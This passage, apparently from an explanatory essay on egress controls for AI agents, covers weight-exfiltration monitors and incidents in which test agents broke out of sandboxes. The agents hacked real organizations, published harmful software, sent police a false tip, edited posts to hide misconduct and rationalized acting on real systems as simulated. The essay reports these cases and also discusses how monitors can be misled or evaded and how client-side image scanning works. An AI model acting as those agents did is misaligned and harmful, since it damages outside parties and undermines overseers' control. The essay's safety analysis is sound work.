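It also covers only tampering with the model's output. If a scheming model itself encoded a secret in its wording, the trusted copy would produce the same words, and the answers would match.

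Suspicious tokens are hard to turn into a useful alarm because honest servers produce mismatches too. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found at least one mismatch in 41–87% of ordinary answers, depending on the model. When they set an alarm to go off at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous, it went off on nearly all honest traffic and missed one kind of leak completely.

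Their replacement collects evidence over many answers. A score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* sets how strongly the monitor reacts. Honest traffic tends to keep the score level or lower it, while a steady excess of mismatches makes it grow. The monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different degree of mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that honest traffic ever sets it off is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, as long as the traffic continues to resemble the sample used for calibration.

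This test caught every simulated leak by an attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed and leaked slowly sometimes escaped. On one model, the monitor missed a leak of about 0.03 bits per token in all 250 answers tested. At that rate, and at two bytes per token, leaking 1 TB of weights would take well over a year.

The gains from compression and checking don't multiply, because compressing an answer leaves the number of tokens unchanged, and each token can still hide as much data as before. With both defenses, a thief who wants to stay hidden needs about 200 days. A thief who doesn't mind setting off the alarm is limited only by the cap, and needs 11 days if the company compresses its answers to 9% of their size. The cap therefore determines how long the company has to respond once the alarm goes off.

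### When customers stop getting answers

The one-day figure assumes that the attacker uses the whole channel, so no customer gets an answer for 24 hours, which even a company with poor monitoring would notice. If the attacker can take only 10% of the traffic without causing an obvious outage, the theft takes ten days. At 1%, it takes 100 days.

The attacker could replace fewer answers with nonsense, alter real ones slightly, or invent many fake customers. Greenblatt expects all three to be hard to sustain, because customers notice strange or poor answers and fake customers in large numbers leave traces.

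Spare capacity weakens this protection. A company has to set its cap above average demand to handle busy periods. If customers use 1 TB a day and the cap is 1.5 TB, an attacker can send 0.5 TB a day without displacing any answers, and finish sending 1 TB in two days. A gate can allow short bursts and still enforce a daily total, but the total has to be high enough for the busiest day. To detect theft in the unused capacity, someone has to compare what leaves with what customers requested.

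### What fits under any cap

A cryptographic key is often 32 bytes (256 bits) long. At the average rate allowed by a cap of 1 TB a day, sending one takes about three-millionths of a second. Even a system that sends only ten yes-or-no answers per problem could leak the whole key over 26 problems. The slow leak that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor missed would transmit the key in fewer than 9,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such rates may slow the theft of weights but don't protect small secrets.

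Many valuable files are between a key and a full set of weights in size. A company may have adapted a public model to its own work and need to protect only the adapter, a much smaller file that holds the changes. If the adapter is 100 MB and the office normally sends out 1 GB a day, leaking it at that rate would take under two and a half hours if nothing else were sent. Secret documents are even easier to leak, because the methods that shrink customers' answers work just as well on stolen text.

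Volume also has little to do with the harm caused by actions and released content. The form that cancels someone's insurance is a few hundred bytes long, and a threatening message can be shorter. A fake intimate image is about the same size as an ordinary photo, so any phone that can send photos can send one.

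## Detecting a breach and stopping the agent

Some harmful output will get past every gate described so far. Someone may configure a gate wrongly, an agent may find a way around it, or the rules may permit something they shouldn't. The damage then depends on how soon somebody notices and how fast they can stop the agent.

Network logs record what crossed the boundary, and transcripts record what an agent read, wrote and did. A classifier, often another AI model, examines this activity as it happens. When it finds something suspicious, it can alert a person, halt the agent automatically, or both. If a breach goes unnoticed at the time, a search of old transcripts may still find it. A classifier can prevent harm only if it checks each action before the action runs. Otherwise, these measures can shorten a breach or help people repair the damage.

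### A boundary that was open by mistake

AI companies test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a made-up organization's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic believed some of these tests were sealed off from the internet, but they were not, and its models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the most serious case, Claude accessed several hundred rows of real data in a database. In another, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

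The earliest of these incidents dates from April, but Anthropic found all three on July 24. It had started looking on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed a breach, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It notified the three organizations on July 27, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had ended in unauthorized access. It was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used for the search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, and found a fourth incident in them. That incident dated from January and had gone undetected for about seven months.

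Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is fairly reassuring about breaches of this kind, but it depends on Claude's ability to recognize misbehavior by other copies of Claude.

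Each run in the four incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A live monitor would have had hours to intervene, whereas the search in July could only establish what had already happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. The company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

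### A working boundary that agents got past

During internal tests at OpenAI, agents got past a boundary meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, dates the agents' first attempts to about April and their first success to late May. Green reports that one OpenAI team saw a sign of the activity in late May and did nothing about it. The company responded on July 4 and 5, after the agents overloaded and crashed an internal service. Its first repair was inadequate, and by July 19 agents had administrator rights on a research cluster.

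Somebody detected this breach early, but OpenAI lost more than five weeks because the person or team that saw the evidence didn't act on it. It lost at least two more weeks because the first response left the agents able to continue. A better classifier would have helped little unless someone had the duty and authority to stop the work when the classifier raised an alert.

OpenAI's monitoring also did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on employees' use of its most advanced models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest.

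### Access that was allowed and misused

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access for a hacking test. Some of the agents used that access to act against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

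In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human volunteer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close and that preventing harm in them depended on people being alert.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs. This isn't a general rate, because AISI had turned off the usual safeguards and some of the tasks contained mistakes that made them harder. The runs also weren't independent, since later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online.

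The agent's actions took place between July 25 and 28. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI thinks a monitor designed to watch the test itself could have caught the behavior sooner. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

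In the second case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, used a web form to send Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general.

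The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, after 72 days. The company disclosed the incident on October 9, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

The false tip, like the form that cancels someone's insurance, went to a permitted website and involved no secret or hijacking. A proxy that allowed only read requests would probably have blocked the submission, but it would also have blocked many of the tasks the test was meant to produce. Searching transcripts for signs of internet access wouldn't help either, because every run in such a test would contain them. A reviewer has to judge whether each action was acceptable, which is much harder.

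### What a live monitor has to find

Serious breaches are rare, which makes them hard to monitor for. In Anthropic's first search, six runs, or about one in 23,500, ended in unauthorized access. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless runs would raise about 141 false alarms. Someone reviewing every alert would find that 96% were false, and might stop reading them carefully, as users do with permission prompts.

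Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, some of which rewarded cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of those flags as false positives. The flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Companies handle the volume of activity by filtering it in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a human response. The first consists of probes, small detectors that examine the model's internal activity. They run on every token, so they have to use little computing power. Suspicious activity then goes to a model for review, and after that to more thorough automated investigation. The later layers can use much more computing power because they handle far fewer cases.

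The whole system still takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used to run the models (inference) wherever it is applied. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company hasn't disclosed how much of its total compute is monitored. If half of all inference were monitored, monitoring would add about 10% to total inference compute.

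The monitor also has to consider a long series of actions together. OpenAI argues that when a model works for hours, days or even weeks, judging each action separately no longer reveals what the whole series is for. For example, every step in filing a false report except the last could look like ordinary browsing.

Anthropic tested several monitors on its past incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behavior reliably. The hacking classifiers that it supplies with Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked all three incidents it first reported, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, but some of the monitors were new and could have been designed with the past incidents in mind, so they may not catch a different kind of breach.

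Anthropic also tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the run. More worryingly, these missed the incident in which Mythos 5 published harmful software, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated that as true. Anthropic's analysis suggests that the model's belief was at least partly a rationalization, since other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize the same evidence as real when they saw it without the rest of the transcript.

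A model can mislead a monitor in this way without scheming, but a scheming model could do it deliberately. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents, but an agent in AISI's test edited its public posts to make them look harmless after someone challenged them. A record that the agent can't change, such as a network log kept outside its sandbox, is better evidence than the agent's own account, and AISI's discovery began with that sort of record.

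If a model loses reward during training whenever a monitor catches it breaking out, it may learn to evade the monitor instead of learning not to break out. Anthropic says it modified its classifier for training environments to avoid encouraging this.

### From alert to halt

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set time limits for its response. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default seems right, since losing some computing time to a false alarm is better than risking a breach that goes on for weeks.

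Once someone decides to stop a run, a central system called Control Room halts it. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum of 35 seconds between the decision and the end of the model's output. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the halt takes place in the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay arises because those systems store each permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output.

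On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The work stopped after two and a half hours.

This was much faster than in the spring, when weeks passed between the first sign and any response. But two and a half hours is five times the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for a decision about a critical boundary. The company may have classed the alert as less urgent. People spent most of that time deciding what to do, and a 35-second halt would have taken up about 0.4% of it.

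The volume caps described earlier give an idea of how much these delays matter. Suppose an attacker is sending data out of a site with a cap of 1 TB a day and can use all of it:

| Delay | Example | Data that could leave |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 35 seconds | OpenAI's maximum time to halt output after a decision | 0.4 GB |
| 30 minutes | OpenAI's time limit for clearing an alert | 21 GB |
| 2.5 hours | OpenAI's response in September | 104 GB |
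| 3 days | The period of misconduct in AISI's test | 3 TB |

A response within hours would keep most of a 1 TB model from leaving the device, but after three days the whole model would have left. A password, a form or a 100 MB adapter would leave in under ten seconds. No response is fast enough to stop that, so the system has to block the action before it runs.

If a model tries hard to probe or escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, Anthropic's new classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's research systems now also stop a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Automatic halts work best for simple facts like this one, because any contact with the internet from a sealed environment is a fault. In a test like AISI's, where agents were allowed online, the classifier would have had to distinguish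 downloading a tool from deceiving a stranger.

Stopping the model may not be enough, because a program the agent has started on another machine can keep running without further output from the model, and an account it has created stays open. AISI ended the runs and isolated the affected machines, then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

### Training and testing without live internet

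The most direct response to these breaches was to remove internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes the move to offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models. According to 日本時事新聞, these environments have three nested barriers: a sandbox, a virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI keeps testing these barriers by having its strongest models attack them.

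After the false police tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It also asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to work offline by default, with a connection only to the model itself, and to verify this before every evaluation. AISI still allows some internet access but now requires a reason for it.

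Verification matters because a test described as offline may still have internet access, as Anthropic's did. The prompts falsely told Claude that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to treat the real systems it reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because these still apply if the sandbox fails.

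Tests are less realistic offline. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a model that can't look up a technique or download a tool may appear less dangerous than it is. Offline training is also less realistic, because an agent that will later search the web for its users has to practice on stored pages, which can't cover everything it will encounter.

Better imitations of the internet could also make a future breach worse. One of Anthropic's models spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. If companies train models in convincing copies of the web, a model that reaches the real internet will have more reason to think it is still in a copy. This is speculative, but it is a good reason to train models to behave as if their actions might be real.

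The other drawback is delay. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. After the September breach, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

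Safety research was among the work delayed. Anthropic paused hacking tests by outside partners, and AISI paused its highest-risk ones. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that most of AISI's testing could resume at the end of September, about two months after the incident. During a pause, a government learns less about what new models can do, while companies may keep developing them. A delay is better than a test that harms outsiders, but it is a reason to build secure test environments before they are needed.

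### Whether containment can be enough

Some security experts conclude from these events that isolation has to be much stronger. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) endorses a warning from the security firm Trail of Bits that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain an agent skilled at hacking. Virtual machine software has too many features that such an agent might exploit. This complicates the earlier advice to prefer widely used components, because their record of withstanding human attackers is weaker evidence that they can withstand an agent able to find flaws nobody has reported.

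This side has good evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that a properly closed boundary would have prevented all four of its incidents. Such a boundary would also have prevented the false tip and the misconduct in AISI's test. Only OpenAI's agents had to defeat a boundary. Most of the failures could therefore have been avoided through ordinary care with settings and permissions, without any advance in alignment science.

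The opposing view is that isolation cannot substitute for a model that behaves well. Anthropic moved closer to this view as it studied its incidents. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. Its later assessment withdrew that judgment and found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete a task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

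Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test, but they still did poorly. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation. Even so, few people would accept a 30% rate if the only other safeguard were a setting that someone might misconfigure.

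A simple formula helps to separate the two positions. The chance of harm in a run is

*P*(harm) = *P*(boundary fails) × *P*(model does harm once it has failed).

If a boundary fails in one run in a thousand and the model then does harm 30% of the time, about three runs in 10,000 end in harm. Halving either rate halves the risk. But the two rates are linked when the model is good at hacking, because a model willing to break rules to complete a task will also look for weaknesses in the boundary, making it fail more often. Better alignment can therefore reduce both rates, while a stronger boundary reduces only the first.

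Alignment is also much harder to verify than a network setting. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models, and that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. During research, when a model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. When employees start using the model for real work, the model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so OpenAI has to depend more on alignment and classifiers.

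This division seems sensible, but it also shows the main limit of containment, which is that a model in a sealed cluster is safer partly because it can't do most of what people want it for. Any company that intends to release a model will eventually have to open the boundary and justify doing so with evidence gathered beforehand. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation even earlier, before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI admits that it is hard to make such safety arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

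Isolation also isn't designed to control what an agent does with a service it is allowed to reach. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, discusses a gym-booking agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. The instructions that led to the false police tip had a similar gap.

Green raises a related concern about groups of agents. In a passage quoted by Willison, he notes that OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but could leave instructions for one another in a shared service, and that these instructions changed the recipients' behavior. Personal assistants that exchange email or edit the same documents could influence one another in a similar way. One hijacked assistant could pass its instructions to the next, which could pass them on again, even if every sandbox worked as designed.

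## Scanning content on the device before it is shared

The false police tip went to a permitted website, and a fake intimate image sent to a friend's phone would go to a permitted contact. Both are small and contain no stolen secrets. A gate has to examine the content itself to stop them while still letting ordinary forms and photos through.

### Known files and new ones

The simplest content check compares an outgoing file with a list of known harmful files. An ordinary hash, a short code computed from a file, doesn't work well for pictures, because changing one pixel changes the whole code. Scanners therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or re-saves a picture. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains how this works for child sexual abuse images. Organizations that may legally hold the images, such as Britain's Internet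 Watch Foundation (IWF), compute the hashes and give companies the list, so the companies never have to possess the pictures.

Matching can't find a picture that nobody has reported yet, so it can't catch an image that a model has just generated. A classifier, here a model trained on both unwanted and innocent pictures, can recognize new images. However, it generally makes more mistakes than matching, and someone has to decide what counts as unwanted.

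Both methods let through anything they don't recognize, as a list of blocked destinations does. Default deny is hardly an option here because it would block every photo that nobody had vetted.

When a scanner finds something, it can warn the user, blur the picture, block it or report it to someone else. A warning leaves the decision with the user. A report sends information about the user off the device, so it is also a kind of egress, which the user may not want. The same detector can trigger any of these responses, but a mistake can do more harm when it leads to a report, which can start a police inquiry, than when it leads to a warning, which wastes a few seconds.

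### Apple's warnings on a child's phone

Apple's Communication Safety scans pictures as a child sends or receives them, and is on by default for users under 18. According to Apple's documentation, if a 15-year-old picks a nude photo to send in Messages, for example, a model on the phone analyzes it. If the model detects nudity, the phone blurs the photo and shows a warning, with options to message a trusted adult, leave the conversation, block the contact or read advice. If the teenager continues, the phone shows a confirmation prompt and suggests alternatives again, but they can still send the photo.

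If a parent has set a passcode, a child under 13 needs the parent to enter it before viewing a flagged picture. Apple describes no such requirement for sending, only a prompt to let a parent see the picture first, so the feature restricts viewing more than sending for this age group.

No sign of a detection leaves the device, and Apple says it doesn't notify parents. If the phone detects nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call, the child can report the sender. Apple then receives the picture and may forward it to the police.

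The detector flags nudity regardless of where a picture came from, so a pupil who had made a fake nude of a classmate would get the same warning as one sending a real photo. But Apple wrote the warning for children under pressure to share, and it may do little to stop a child who wants to humiliate somebody. Outside Apple's own apps, the check works only in apps whose developers have built it in.

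### Phones that refuse nude images

HMD sells a children's phone, the Fuse, that blocks nude images outright (HMD, 2025). Its detector, HarmBlock, comes from the British firm SafeToNet and monitors the camera and the screen, so it doesn't rely on each app's developer to add detection. It is meant to prevent a child from filming, sending, seeing or saving nude images, even during a livestream. TechRadar's *'It could change lives'* reports a test in which HarmBlock returned the user to the previous screen within seconds. That is quick enough for a child who comes across pornography by accident, but if outgoing video takes as long to detect, a viewer could record the first few seconds of a livestream.

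According to Positive News' *The smartphone for children that blocks porn*, HarmBlock also deletes files that contain nudity. Mistakes are harder to undo when a file is deleted than when it is blurred. For example, a parent could lose a photo they took to show a doctor a rash.

According to a footnote on Vodafone's page for the phone, HarmBlock had a "weighted average accuracy of up to 95%" in SafeToNet's own tests. A parent can't tell from one accuracy figure how many nude images get through and how many innocent ones the phone blocks. For example, if one image in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

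### What companies look for

Companies have long scanned outgoing content, a practice called data-loss prevention. Software on an employee's laptop checks a file when the employee attaches it to an email, uploads it, copies it to a USB drive or pastes from it into a chatbot. Some rules match patterns, such as the 16 digits of a payment card. The last digit of a card number is a checksum, but one in ten random strings of digits also passes, so the software also looks for nearby words such as "expires". Other rules compare the text with hashes of the company's customer list or with fingerprints of confidential documents.

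The usual responses are to log the event, warn the employee and ask for a reason, or block the transfer. The company owns the laptop, writes the rules, and has copies of the documents it wants to protect. None of these conditions holds for a newly made picture on a private phone.

This kind of scanning catches accidental leaks well. It is weaker against an agent that has a reason to hide what it is sending, because a model can easily paraphrase a document until no fingerprint matches. Information-flow labels survive paraphrasing, so pattern scanning is better as a lightweight second check alongside them than as a substitute.

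### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose people share 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful images and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 harmful images and 9,999 harmless ones, so slightly less than 1% of its 10,094 flags are correct.

The earlier formula for approved commands also works for flagged images. When harm is rare, the result depends mostly on how rare it is and on how often the detector flags innocent images. Catching all 100 harmful images would raise the share only from 0.94% to 0.99%. The table keeps the catch rate at 95% and changes the other two numbers:

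| Harmful images | Innocent images wrongly flagged | Right flags per million images | Wrong flags per million images | Share of flags that are right |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

Whether a detector with a 1% false positive rate is good enough depends on what happens when it flags an image. A child who shares 20 innocent photos a day would get a mistaken warning about every five days, which is tolerable. If each flag led to a report, the same detector would send investigators nearly 10,000 innocent images for every 95 harmful ones.

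Human review can remove most of the errors before anything reaches the police. At ten seconds per image, reviewing the 10,094 flagged images would take about 28 hours, which is manageable. But the reviewers would see thousands of innocent private pictures, and a nudity detector's false flags are likely to include family photos of children at the beach.

### Apple's withdrawn plan

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compare each photo's hash with a list, using cryptography designed to reveal nothing about photos that didn't match. Apple's reviewers could see the matching photos only after an account had about 30 of them. Anyone could avoid the scan by turning off iCloud backup for photos.

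The threshold was a sensible response to the base-rate problem. If one innocent photo in a million matched by chance, a library of 10,000 photos would contain 0.01 false matches on average, and 30 false matches would be practically impossible as long as the errors were independent. The same threshold would not work for a classifier as weak as the one in the example. With a 1% error rate, the same library would contain about 100 false flags, and nearly everyone with a library that size would cross the threshold.

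Errors stop being independent when someone causes them on purpose. Researchers soon published attacks on Apple's hash function, including ways to construct a picture with a chosen hash. Apple delayed the launch, then dropped the plan in December 2022. Abelson and colleagues praise Apple for publishing the design, but conclude that even some of the field's best engineers had not managed to make such a system secure, trustworthy and effective.

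### The case against client-side scanning

Client-side scanning means searching content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. It lets a messaging company scan content that end-to-end encryption prevents it from reading on its servers. Abelson and colleagues, 14 security researchers including some inventors of modern cryptography, call it "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed".

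Their main objection is that a scanner on a phone could examine everything stored there, including notes the owner never meant to send, whereas a scanner on a company's server can examine only what people upload. Limiting the phone scanner to abuse images, or to pictures the user is about to share, is a policy decision that a government could reverse with a software update. The scanner would then be searching the whole device, so it would no longer be an egress control.

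Users would also find it hard to check which images the scanner was set to detect. The public can't inspect a list of abuse images, because possessing the images is a crime. A government could order the company to add pictures of a protest or a political rival, and an attacker could get pictures added through bribery or hacking. Abelson and colleagues want independent experts to have legal permission to audit the images behind any such list.

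Putting the scanner on millions of phones also gives attackers a copy to study. Someone who wanted to frame a journalist could experiment until they had an innocent-looking picture that triggered a report, then send it to the journalist. The scanner's list of hashes can also leak information about victims. One researcher found that hashes from PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used system, can be turned back into 26-by-26-pixel thumbnails, sometimes clear enough to identify a person.

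Some of the people who might misuse a scanner are close to the person being scanned, just as abusers are often close to their victims. If the scanner alerts a family member, a controlling partner could learn what someone has been sending, or parents could learn that their child is gay.

The main historical example is China, which in 2009 ordered that all new PCs come with a filter called Green Dam. The government presented it as protection against pornography, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them. A bug allowed any website the user visited to take over the computer. The case shows that the danger is real, but it is weak evidence of what a democracy would do with the same tool, because China already censored the internet.

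Abelson and colleagues say their analysis applies no matter whom the scanner notifies, even if it only warns the user. That seems too strong. A phone that blurs a picture without reporting it to anyone can't be used to frame its owner or send evidence to the police, and Apple's current warnings avoid most of the harms on the list. The remaining risk is that a later update adds reporting to a detector already on every phone.

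### Replies from child-protection bodies and governments

Supporters reply that not scanning also does serious harm. The UK government's announcement *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* cites a finding that 91% of child sexual abuse reports recorded in 2024 contained images the children had taken themselves. Many of these children had been groomed or coerced. A server can find such a picture only after the child has sent it, and by then the abuser has a copy to use for blackmail. Blocking the picture in the camera or at the point of sharing could prevent the crime. The National Crime Agency supports device restrictions for this reason.

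The IWF also supports them. In the same announcement, the UK government says companies must not threaten privacy or collect any data. This nearly accepts the critics' main point, since it calls for blocking content on the device without reporting it. The IWF argues that when messaging companies scan for known images, the matching is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, replied to the critics in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022). They insisted that "details matter", and that arguing in generalities or with hyperbole would almost certainly lead to the wrong outcome. They are right that a warning, a block and a secret report need separate assessments. But a detailed design specifies only how a system works at launch, and much of the critics' case is about what happens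 to it later.

Some supporters have reservations about how it will work. Barnardo's, a children's charity, wants any system to support children who share images and not shame them. SWGfL, an online-safety charity, wants evidence that the measures work in practice and are proportionate.

### Britain's plan for every phone

In June 2026, the British government gave Apple and Google three months to block nude images on children's devices. In September it decided that their offers fell short. *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* committed the government to legislation. Nandy, the culture secretary, credited Apple with preventing children from sharing nude images on iMessage and FaceTime, although Apple's documentation describes warnings that a teenager can dismiss.

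The plan goes much further than those warnings. According to the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), it must be impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send a nude image, in the camera or in any app. The filters must be on by default, and only an adult who has passed a robust age check may turn them off. The government has promised to introduce the legislation as soon as possible, but The Star's *UK to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids’ devices* (2026) reports that it has given no timetable. The government may reconsider the legislation if the companies act first.

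Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that privacy experts object to the plan because it means scanning on the device. The announced principles don't mention reporting anyone, which makes the plan less intrusive than the systems Abelson and colleagues mainly had in mind. But it would put a detector on every phone and require adults to prove their age before they could photograph themselves. No classifier can meet the standard of "impossible", either. Setting the detector to miss almost nothing would make it block many more innocent pictures, and some nude images would still get through.

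### Europe's retreat from scanning encrypted messages

The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that would have let authorities order companies to search for abuse material, including in encrypted messages. According to the Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position*, earlier versions would have forced encrypted services to scan on users' devices. The member states dropped mandatory detection orders from their position in November 2025, and negotiations with the European Parliament began the following month.

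Meanwhile, temporary EU rules allow companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. The previous rules lapsed on April 3, 2026, after the Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending them, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. Europol's director expressed grave concern about losing the reports from this scanning. The EU adopted replacement rules in July, which last until April 2028.

The text, printed in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to cover a message that a phone scans just before encrypting it, which would exclude client-side scanning too. To address the base-rate problem, the rules require a person to confirm any new image or any suspected grooming before the company reports it, and require companies to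 publish their false-alarm rates.

The permanent law is still under negotiation. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reports that a sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on scanning private chats. The negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) uses a leaked German diplomatic cable from November to describe the remaining dispute. At least nine countries want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants searches only for known images, only on specific users and only with prior approval. The next round is due on December 8.

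The base-rate arithmetic shows that the Parliament's approach would be more accurate. Limiting searches to known images allows a much lower false-alarm rate, and limiting them to suspects raises the share of searched images that are harmful, as in the last row of the table. But targeted searches will miss abusers whom nobody suspects, and matching against known images will miss every new image, including nearly all newly generated ones.

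### When the device's owner makes the fake

None of the checks described so far would stop an adult who generates a fake intimate image of a colleague from sending it to a friend. Communication Safety is for children. Britain's plan would let adults turn the filter off after proving their age. The EU's rules concern child abuse and exclude encrypted messages.

A stricter law could require a nudity detector on every adult's phone, but many adults willingly send each other nude photos, and the pixels don't show whether the person depicted consented. A gate could perhaps require proof of consent, but the sender could lie, and couples would have to register their private photos. Detecting synthetic pictures wouldn't reliably identify the ones shared without consent either, because someone may have made a synthetic picture of themselves, and a real photo shared without permission does the same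 kind of harm.

The owner can also avoid the filter. Anderson's checkpoint had to be tamper-proof and always invoked, and neither is realistic on a machine whose owner chooses the software. Someone blocked in one app can use another app, or a computer without the filter. If the phone blocks the export of a picture, the owner can photograph the screen with a second phone. These limits matter less on a child's phone, where the parent controls the settings and the child may have no other device.

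When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer, where no outside company checks requests or could refuse them. Safety filters are often separate programs from the image model, and the user doesn't have to run them. Other people may also publish versions trained to make sexual images. The developer can make the original model worse at producing such images by leaving them out of the training data, but can't recall copies already in circulation.

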